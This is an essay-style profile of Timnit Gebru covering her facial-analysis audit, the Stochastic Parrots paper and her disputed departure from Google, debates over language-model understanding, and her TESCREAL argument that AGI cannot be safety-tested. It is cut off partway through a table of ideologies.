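# Timnit Gebru's critique of AGI ambitions, longtermism and the TESCREAL bundle

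## Timnit Gebru and the Gender Shades audit of facial analysis

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems harm the people companies and governments use them on. She earned her doctorate at Stanford in computer vision, which extracts information from images, and co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit working to bring more Black people into the field. After working at Microsoft Research, she co-led Google's Ethical AI team until her disputed departure in December 2020. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Democracy Now!, in *Deep Unlearning* (2026), describes as a group of academics, activists and engineers. In September 2026 she became one of that year's four winners of the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize for work on social and environmental problems (Mellor 2026). Right Livelihood's invitation to the ceremony, *2026 Award Presentation*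 (2026), lists "unchecked AI development" among the entrenched powers that the winners oppose.

Outside computer science, Gebru is best known for her part in a dispute over where AI is heading. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the term refers to a hoped-for AI system able to do most or all intellectual tasks. Gebru argues that nobody can build it safely. Many others who worry about AGI are chiefly concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future. Much of the money for research on that risk has come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. Some effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. The AI safety research community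 studies how to keep advanced AI from causing accidents or catastrophe, including human extinction. Gebru belongs to a different community, AI ethics, which studies the harms of AI already in use, such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation. She made her name there with an audit of facial analysis software.

### What the audit tested

The audit began with an art installation that Joy Buolamwini was building as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, in which people controlled coloured patterns by moving their heads. According to MIT News, her team used a commercial program to track the faces and accidentally found what looked like bias in the tracking. Buolamwini investigated and became first author of the resulting paper.

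*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how often commercial software misclassifies a person's gender from a photograph of their face. This is a form of facial analysis. Facial recognition is a different task that matches one face against another, either to confirm that two photographs show the same person or to search a database for someone's identity. *Gender Shades* did not test facial recognition, and much of the later argument concerned that fact.

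Developers score such software on a benchmark, a fixed set of photographs with known answers. The benchmarks of the time contained few dark-skinned women. Researchers often built them by running a face detector over a large photo collection and keeping the faces it found, so groups that the detector tended to miss were left out of the benchmark too. The makers of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, used no detector and aimed for geographic diversity, yet 79.6% of the people in it had lighter skin. Only 22 of its 500 subjects (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, so a program could get all of them wrong and still score 95.6% if it got everyone else right.

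Buolamwini and Gebru therefore made their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) because their parliaments had a high share of women and the two groups' populations were towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Politicians were suitable because they are public figures whose governments post their photographs under permissive licences.

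"Gender Shades" sorted the faces by skin type because racial categories vary between countries and cover a wide range of skin colours. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk and which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist settled the final skin types. The paper then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", which reduces the effect of small errors in judging skin type from a photograph. The annotators based gender labels on names, titles and appearance. The paper used only two gender categories, as the commercial products did, and called that view of gender reductionist.

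In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the percentage of faces each product misclassified.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

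For a question with two possible answers, an error rate of 34.7% is dreadful. A coin would manage 50%.

The Microsoft row shows how an average can hide such a failure. An overall error rate is the sum of the group rates, each weighted by the group's share of the benchmark. Darker women were 21.3% of the parliamentarians, so they contributed about 4.4 points (0.213 × 20.8) to the overall error rate of 6.3%. Darker men added 1.5 points, lighter women 0.4 and lighter men nothing. About one fifth of the people therefore accounted for about 70% of the mistakes, which a buyer who saw only "93.7% accurate" could not have known. An unbalanced benchmark can hide even more. If the same group rates held on a benchmark with IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's overall error rate would fall to about 2.2% without any change in the software.

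The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and to vary less in pose, which could have contributed to the gap in error rates. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where image quality matched the European standard and the parliament included 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned members. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else, so image quality does not explain most of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that skin colour itself may not be the cause, because it may go along with face shapes or styles of self-presentation that were rare in the companies' training data.

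### The retest and Amazon's objections

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017, two months before the press named them. All three released new versions within about seven months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reran the test in August 2018 and published the results in 2019. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

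Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's product, Rekognition, misclassified 31.4% of darker women and no lighter men. For Kairos, a much smaller firm, the rates were 22.5% and zero. The speed of the three updates suggests that public naming made the difference, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is unknown how fast either had been improving on its own.

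Amazon's response, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, by Matt Wood, an executive at its cloud division, AWS, called the study misleading. Wood objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis but drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which uses different technology and different training data. He also said they had not disclosed a confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a user discards the software's answer, and had used a version that predated Amazon's November update. Amazon tested the new version on more than 12,000 images covering six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in gender classification.

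The first objection is correct but limited. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about nearly all the news coverage and compared the two tasks to apple trees and apple sauce. Anyone who cites Gender Shades as proof that police software misidentifies a third of Black women has misread it. Still, Amazon sold gender classification as a product, and the distinction doesn't excuse that product's error rate.

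The point about thresholds also has some merit. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women on its own replication of the test, while the retest found 17.0%, largely because IBM counted only answers with confidence above 99%. But discarding low-confidence answers makes almost any system look more accurate, and Wood himself said that users searching a photo catalogue often accept a lower threshold. He recommended 99% for police use of facial recognition. The post gave no error rates by group for Amazon's internal test, which sorted people by ethnicity, so outsiders could not compare it with the audit.

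Twenty-six researchers published a reply defending the audit and calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. They argued that bias in either facial analysis or facial recognition is a reason to worry about the other, and that no law required police to follow Amazon's recommended settings. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year and IBM left the facial recognition market.

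### Official tests since 2019

By December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had tested whether bias in facial analysis carries over to facial recognition. It tested 189 recognition algorithms, which were most of the industry's output but did not include Amazon's. In one-to-one matching, false positives, where software links photographs of two different people, were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In searches of a database of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, African American women had especially high false-positive rates.

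So the critics' suspicion was right, although Gender Shades had not established it. The size of the problem varied enormously between products, and NIST (2019) reported that the most equitable algorithms in database searches were also among the most accurate. Biometric Update noted in *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics* that the agency advised caution in drawing conclusions from earlier studies, including Buolamwini's.

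NIST continues to measure demographic differences in facial recognition. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, its guide to the current results for database searches, was last updated in December 2025. It highlights an example in which the false-match rate is about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. In another example, no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women. The makeup of the database affects these ratios, because a search is more likely to return a false match when the database holds more people who resemble the person in the photograph. NIST's test database contains more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which explains a small part of the 200-fold difference. It contains fewer than half as many West African women as East European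 women, so the number of West African women in the database cannot alone explain their higher rate.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* (March 2025), which covers one-to-one matching, gives different causes for false negatives and false positives. False negatives depend heavily on photography, and can occur when a camera underexposes dark skin. Better cameras will not eliminate false positives, which occur even in excellent pictures. One possible reason is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from the group concerned.

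None of this is much evidence about gender classification today, and the 2017 figures describe products that their makers have long since replaced or withdrawn. Age estimation software is a closer comparison, since it also guesses an attribute from a face. Biometric Update, in *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, reported from NIST's May 2026 results that differences between groups were shrinking among the newest entries.

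Recognition errors still matter because people act on them. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from FAS, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026 that followed a mistaken match. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not. A more accurate algorithm might have prevented her arrest, and checking the footage would have prevented it too.

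### Datasheets and model cards

Gebru concluded from this work that developers should document what they make, as electronics manufacturers do. Even a cheap electronic component comes with a datasheet giving its operating limits, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which she and six co-authors first circulated in 2018, proposes something similar for every dataset. Its creators would state why they made it, whom or what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, whether the people in it consented, and which uses to avoid.

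The question about consent soon proved important. IBM responded to Gender Shades in part by assembling a more diverse set of faces, but it took them from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr with no idea that they might be used this way.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), whose first author was Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead at Google, applies the same idea to finished systems. A model card is a short document that states what a system is for, which uses fall outside its scope, and how well it performs for different groups and for combinations of groups, such as older women. Many AI developers now publish documents they call model cards, but the developer usually writes the card and can leave out anything embarrassing.

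Together, the two papers recommend that developers state what a system is for, document its data, and test it for that use on the people it will affect. Buolamwini and Gebru could apply that standard to a gender classifier because it had one task and they could check its answers. Gebru later argued that a system meant to do everything cannot meet that standard.

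## The Stochastic Parrots paper and the dispute over her exit from Google

In 2020 the most general-purpose software was the large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Today's chatbots and agents are built on such models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in June 2020, was trained on almost half a trillion words and could write sonnets, jokes and computer code. Google already used a smaller model, BERT, in its search engine. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), published in WIRED, reports that 40 Google employees met that September to discuss the technology's future and that Gebru's team was not invited.

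That month Gebru messaged Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to ask whether she had written anything about the ethics of these models. Bender had not, so they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in Margaret Mitchell and three others from Google. The paper was a survey with no new experiments. One academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road".

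### What the paper argued

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) began *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the environmental harm and expense of large models, and who bears them. Training a large model takes a lot of electricity, and climate change hits poor countries first. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 people in Sudan recently affected by floods, to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Money was also a barrier, since in machine translation a gain of 0.1 points on a standard quality score had cost about $150,000 in computing, which few university departments could afford.

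"Stochastic Parrots" also raised concerns about the training text. Developers had collected too much for anyone to know what it contained, and its size did not make it representative. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, by following links from Reddit, a site whose American users in 2016 were 67% men and 64% aged 18 to 29. Filtering could make the skew worse. One widely used collection left out every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual, which removed pornography but also pages where gay and transgender people wrote for one another. Gebru repeated the argument in August 2026, telling Democracy Now! that the internet "represents hegemonic views".

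Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for a dataset that is undocumented and now too big to document. Their remedy, which extends Gebru's datasheets, was to set a documentation budget first and collect only as much text as it covers. Developers who followed that rule could hardly have built GPT-3. The evidence of bias was solid, since earlier studies had found that BERT linked mentions of disability with negative words and that GPT-3 could answer harmless prompts with abuse. It is less clear that only smaller datasets could fix this. Bender and colleagues briefly considered retraining a finished model on better-chosen examples, which developers now do routinely, and warned that somebody still has to choose the examples well.

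"Stochastic Parrots" also argued that language models were drawing researchers away from better ideas. It found that about 26% of a sample of papers published at three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Models were scoring well on tests of language understanding, but some did so by exploiting accidental clues in the questions, and their scores fell when researchers removed the clues. This work took effort away from methods that need less data, which most of the world's languages would require. This is the hardest of the paper's arguments to judge, because nobody knows what the neglected approaches would have produced with the same money.

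The paper's title comes from its last argument, that readers imagine a writer who means something even when there is none. A language model, Bender and colleagues wrote, has no communicative intent and no model of the world or of its reader. It works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, using probabilities and "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning themselves and may then trust text that no person is accountable for. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook greeting, "good morning", into "attack them". Extremists could also use a model to fill a message board with posts that seem to come from sympathisers.

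The paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", but size matters more to some of its arguments than to others. Cost and the amount of undocumented text clearly grow with size. But a small model trained on the same Reddit links would pick up much the same prejudices, and the 2017 mistranslation involved a two-word phrase.

### The energy figure and its correction

The paper's figure for the emissions from training one model was badly wrong. To show how training could affect the climate, Bender and colleagues compared an average person's emissions, about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, with 284 tonnes for training a single model using "neural architecture search", about 57 times as much. This method automatically searches through many possible network designs. Google researchers had used it to try to improve on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

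The 284 tonnes came from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, who had not run the search themselves. They took the 979 million training steps that Google had reported and worked out that a machine with eight graphics processors would need 274,120 hours to perform them. They multiplied the hours by the machine's power draw, by 1.58 for cooling and other overheads, and by average US emissions per kilowatt-hour:

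274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 × 0.954 lb per kWh ≈ 626,000 lb, or 284 tonnes

The estimate was wrong about the training hours. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every design was trained at full size, but Google's researchers had searched using a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best designs. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) put the actual figure at 3.2 tonnes, about eight months of one person's emissions. Most of the team worked at Google, including Jeff Dean, its head of research. By their account, the estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation and 88 times too high for Google, which had more efficient chips and data centres.

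Bender and colleagues also made the mistake of describing the search as the training of one model, even though developers can reuse a search's result many times. Training the larger standard Transformer once, with no search, produced 192 pounds of carbon dioxide by Strubell's estimate, or about six days of a person's emissions.

Patterson and colleagues published their correction in April 2021, a month after the paper appeared. It invalidated the example, but the concern about emissions remained. They estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the figure they had debunked, and this estimate did cover only one model. They also noted that most companies use more energy running a model than training it, a possibility that Bender and colleagues had raised.

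Google's researchers were more hopeful about the total. Patterson and colleagues wrote that the "long-feared explosion" in data-centre energy use had not happened. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that good practice had cut the emissions from training a Transformer 65-fold in two years.

Efficiency did improve, but companies also built far more. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World (April 2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. That is enough to train GPT-3 about 377,000 times. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable (November 2026) reported in *IEA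 Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. These figures measure electricity and include plenty of computing unrelated to language models, so they don't refute a forecast about the carbon footprint of training. They do show that Bender and colleagues were right to want energy use considered early. Gebru now goes further and thinks AI data centres aren't really necessary, according to Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*.

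### How Gebru left Google

Several senior people at Google knew about the paper while Gebru was writing it. When she told Dean about it in October 2020, he replied that the subject was not his area but that he would learn from reading the paper. Simonite reports that the paper passed Google's internal review and was submitted to a conference.

On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told Gebru on a video call to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. On Thanksgiving Day her manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of objections that Kacholia had told him not to hand over. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the list included the objection that the paper was too bleak, but no specific changes to make. Gebru replied the next day with six pages of argument and a request for guidance on revising the paper. Kacholia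 answered on 30 November. Gebru told MIT Technology Review two weeks later that Kacholia had only asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to make sure her team would not be too unsettled. The second went to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, the AI lab that included her team. In it she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and dismissed its diversity programmes as a waste of time.

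The following night one of Gebru's staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia, who refused the conditions and wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". Kacholia added that parts of the mailing-list message were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her, but Google maintained that she had resigned.

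| Point in dispute | Dean and Google | Gebru | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the job ended | She resigned | Google fired her | She offered to leave later if Google refused her conditions; Kacholia refused them and ended the job at once |
| Approval | The authors skipped the proper process | Google had never stopped a paper in this way before, in her experience | Simonite reports that it passed internal review |
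| Quality | Below Google's standard, partly because it left out newer work on energy efficiency | It had 128 citations, and many of the researchers cited had received drafts | The conference's reviewers accepted it |
| Motive | The paper's faults and her conduct as a manager | Racism, sexism and censorship | Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper, or why |

"Fired" describes Gebru's exit from Google more completely than "resigned", though it omits her threat to leave. She had proposed to go after a handover, and Google chose the date without telling her first.

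Dean's complaint about the energy section was fairer than his critics allowed. The section gave a figure of 284 tonnes, which was 88 times too high, and Google, which had run the search, was in a good position to say so. But authors normally respond to such criticism by revising, and Gebru had asked what to revise. The published paper still gives the same figure.

Google later said that managers had been guarded about their objections because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company. One employee told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with rival teams. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she did not think her exit was only about the paper.

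By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed an open letter that called Gebru's dismissal "unprecedented research censorship". Mitchell, the team's other leader, ran a script to pull notes on alleged discrimination from her work email. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Dean told staff he was sorry Google had not handled Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity". The company began to require more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive research. Bengio left Google for Apple.

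The paper came out in March 2021 with four listed authors, one of them under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The other Google researchers were not listed, but Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, later credited them as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, correctly predicted that the controversy would bring the paper a very wide readership.

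Gebru concluded that researchers needed somewhere to work without funding from technology companies or the military. She launched DAIR in December 2021, modelling it on her Google team and Black in AI. Her fullest account of these events will be *Deep Unlearning*, a mixture of memoir and manifesto due out in the United States on 16 February 2027, according to Simon & Schuster, and in Britain two weeks later. Verso, the British publisher, says it runs from her years as a refugee to her break with Google. Brittle Paper (2026) quotes her as saying that editors cut 50,000 words.

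### Are language models still stochastic parrots?

In an October 2026 interview with the Chinese news site The Paper, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*, Gebru said that companies have added many fancy extras to models like GPT-3 but have not changed the underlying mechanism. She argued that chatbots still don't understand what they are saying, and that nobody can rely on their output to be true even when it is. As evidence, she cited an incident that the interviewer had described from American press reports. According to those reports, a US military AI system wrongly identified an ordinary merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and the navy was preparing to board it when an officer discovered that the report was AI-generated and wrong. She said two countries had nearly gone to war over something a chatbot made up.

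The mathematical results of that autumn suggest the opposite. One concerns matrix multiplication, a way of combining two square tables of numbers that is used in much of scientific computing. The school method takes about n³ steps for n-by-n tables, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Over several decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Many expected it to reach 2 eventually, which is the lowest possible value because just writing out the answer takes n² steps. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, and on 24 November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. With this exponent, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 for very large tables. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that outside researchers have re-proved the faster method.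 The November paper also states the exponent in a form that Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, can verify.

Gebru told The Paper that she gives no credit to claims by people from these companies about their models' abilities. She wants published papers, open data and code, and time for other academics to check the claims. Outsiders can check the matrix result this way, but she could not have addressed it because it appeared six weeks after her interview.

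Her answer combines a claim about how models are trained with claims that they lack understanding and that their output is unreliable. The first claim is now only partly true. Developers still begin by training a model to predict text, and the model still produces its answers piece by piece. But they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. This adds information about whether an answer is correct, which is different from how words tend to combine, so the 2021 definition fits GPT-3 better than it fits its successors. An invented fact such as the merchant ship is weak evidence about the mechanism that produced it, because people who understand a subject well also make things up.

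Bender and colleagues argued from both experiment and principle that language models lack understanding. In the experiments, models passed tests by picking up accidental clues. That cannot explain the matrix proof, since there was no answer key to leak clues and most experts would have guessed the wrong answer. The argument from principle is that a model trained only on the form of language has no access to its meaning. A defender can reply that form alone goes further in mathematics than in any other subject. Lean itself checks proofs by manipulating symbols, and nobody thinks it understands them. This is a fair reply, but "haphazardly" is certainly the wrong word for a system that can settle a question that defeated mathematicians for decades. If it can do that without understanding, we can infer little from its lack of understanding about what it will be able to do.

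The claim about reliability has held up best, and the mathematics supports it. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of them the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made no publishable progress on roughly nine in ten. The Xena Project (November 2026) counted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Readers don't have to trust the model for those papers, but they need a mathematician to check the rest. The officer who stopped the boarding had no such check for a claim about a ship's cargo,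 and had to find out where the report came from.

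## The TESCREAL paper and its argument against building AGI

After leaving Google, Gebru shifted her attention from how companies build large language models to why they want a machine that can do everything. She suspected that eugenics was part of the answer. Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human stock, first by controlling who has children and later through genetic and other technology. She took the idea to Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who had spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it, and they began writing a paper together.

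In July 2023 they described the work at a live event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* They had kept losing the thread of their argument because whenever they named someone, they had to explain which movements that person belonged to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom alone belonged to several. So they shortened the list to the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

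The term "TESCREAL" spread before the paper was published. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a while, according to *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023). "The TESCREAL Bundle" (Gebru and Torres, 2024) appeared in April 2024 in a special issue on AI and power of the online journal First Monday. The issue's editors argued in *Naming power* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024) that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications will print.

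The paper combines two arguments, either of which could be right without the other. The engineering argument is that nobody can test AGI for safety, and the historical argument is that the wish to build it descends from eugenics.

### Why nobody can test a system for everything

Engineers test a product against a specification, which states its inputs, its expected outputs, and how much error is tolerable under what conditions. They can write one for a system with a defined task, which Gebru calls well scoped, but not for an unscoped system, which is offered for any task. In the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres conclude that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

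Globaia's guide to the paper, *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, collects several definitions of AGI, but they do not help a tester much. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who edited the first book on AGI, described a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". Neither definition specifies which inputs to give the system or which outputs to accept.

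Speech recognition is easier. A recording goes in and the words spoken should come out, so a tester can calculate a word error rate: the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number actually spoken. Gebru (2026), in *Frugal AI*, gives an example from Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes and translates speech and that some doctors use for patient notes. By her account, someone said "I think he was wearing a necklace" and Whisper wrote "He was holding a terror knife and he killed a bunch of people". Turning the seven spoken words into that transcript takes at least 12 changes, for instance dropping two words, replacing two and adding eight:

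(2 + 2 + 8) ÷ 7 ≈ 1.71, or an error rate of 171%

A hospital could run the same calculation on thousands of recordings and refuse any product above a set limit.

If the hospital buys a general chatbot instead, one doctor might ask it whether a patient can safely take two drugs together, another might want a letter to an insurer, and a patient's widow might want comfort. Each request needs its own test, and the last has no correct answer to score against. Writing good letters is little evidence that the chatbot can answer drug questions, and people will also make requests that no tester anticipated. In 2022, Meta advertised that its science model Galactica could summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and more. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days, when users had produced authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass.

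Whisper is an awkward example for Gebru, though. She blames the "one giant model" approach for the text it makes up, but transcribing speech is about as well defined as a task can be, and Whisper still failed at it. The gender classifiers in her own audit also had a single task, and they misclassified up to a third of darker-skinned women. Defining a task makes failures easier to find, but they can still be common.

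Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can answer the engineering argument by pointing out that they now test general models for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Each company sets thresholds in advance, and a model that crosses one is supposed to get stronger safeguards or stay unreleased. In effect, the companies replace the question of whether a model is safe, which is impossible to answer, with narrower questions that tests can address.

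These tests cover only the dangers on the list, so a model could pass them all and still give the doctor the wrong answer about the two drugs. They measure what a model can do when asked, not what it will do unprompted, and a low score may mean only that the testers failed to draw the ability out. Testers can be unsure even when the danger is well defined. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons.

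A better reply is that the intended use can set the scope of testing. Nobody tests a laptop or a new employee for every job they might ever do. A hospital that wants a chatbot only to summarise discharge letters can test it on discharge letters. This works as long as the hospital uses the chatbot only for those letters, which is hard when the supplier is advertising it for everything else.

It works less well the more a system decides for itself what to do, as most people expect AGI to. Some researchers who want to make AGI safe accept this. In *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, a former engineer recalls that everyone at his old firm knew exactly what each component was supposed to output. By contrast, he says, nobody knows what an "AGI Jeff Bezos" should be doing at any given moment, which "is the whole point". Such a machine would be useful because it could handle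 situations its makers had not foreseen.

Gebru's argument is stronger against AGI than against today's chatbots. It shows that testing alone could never establish that AGI is safe. Whether people should still build it depends on whether its safety could be assured some other way, such as by reliably giving a machine good aims. AI safety researchers are looking for such a method. Gebru thinks engineers should stop trying to build AGI and build systems they can specify.

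### What Gebru would build instead

Gebru instead proposes many small models, each made for a defined task by people who know the setting. "Frugal AI", an interview published before the February 2026 AI summit in India, gives Te Hiku Media in New Zealand as an example. Te Hiku collects recordings to help revive the Māori language, and Māori speakers have been keen to contribute. When an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku refused, saying its work had to serve Māori people first.

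Gebru also works with Lesan and Ghana NLP, which make tools for Ethiopian and Ghanaian languages respectively. Both are at a disadvantage because they cover few languages, however good their software is. When Meta announced No Language Left Behind, a single model that it said could translate 200 languages, 55 of them African, some investors told small firms to close, saying Meta had solved the problem. Customers told the firms to come back when they covered more languages. Gebru proposes a federation in which such groups share data and offer their tools through one interface, so that a customer who needs Amharic and Twi can deal with one supplier.

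The groups could also share computers. DAIR calculated that a cluster costing $400,000 to buy would replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year. At those prices, the cluster would pay for itself in about ten weeks, or somewhat longer with the cost of electricity and staff included.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much it could do with limited resources, Gebru was pleased by its ingenuity but disappointed that it had built another large language model, asking, "Why do we need chatbots?"

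Several hundred million people could answer her, and the interview contains no figures comparing the small language tools with the large models. This is a pity, because anyone could run that comparison on translation. The case for ownership is stronger, because Te Hiku can decide who uses Māori recordings, while a speaker whose words end up in a general model's training data has no say in who uses them.

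There is good evidence that scoped systems can achieve a great deal. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and blind tests against shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published confirmed its accuracy. Google DeepMind, which made it, was founded to build AGI. But the mathematical results of autumn 2026 came from a general model, and nobody had built a small tool for those problems. Narrow tools can also be harmful. Gebru lists face and gait recognition, tasks that a government can specify precisely, among the "bad things" in her own field of computer vision.

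### Two waves of eugenics and seven ideologies

The historical argument begins with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He had already claimed that "judicious marriages" over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. His followers encouraged people they judged fit to have more children and tried to stop the rest from having any. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany modelled its own programme on California's.

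Gebru and Torres call this first-wave eugenics. It worked by changing who reproduced, so it needed many generations. The second wave followed genetic engineering, which raised the possibility of altering people within one generation. Jaiswal (2025) dates this wave to the 1990s in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Its supporters reject any link with the discrimination of the first wave. It is usually called "liberal eugenics" because it leaves the decision to individuals, though Torres doubts that it would stay voluntary in practice.

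Whether the comparison with eugenics holds depends on what made eugenics wrong. If it was the coercion and racism, taking a drug to improve one's memory is nothing like it, but a voluntary programme can still be wrong in the same way if the problem was ranking people as better and worse stock. Gebru and Torres argue that this ranking survives in the seven ideologies.

| Ideology | Central idea | Beginnings |
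|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind | Huxley's essay of 1957; a movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, with help from free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon cause an abrupt break in history, the "singularity" | The word dates from 1991 |
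| Cosmism | Our descendants, some of them digital, should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Nineteenth-century Russia; Goertzel's manifesto of 2010 |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better, above all about AI | The website LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
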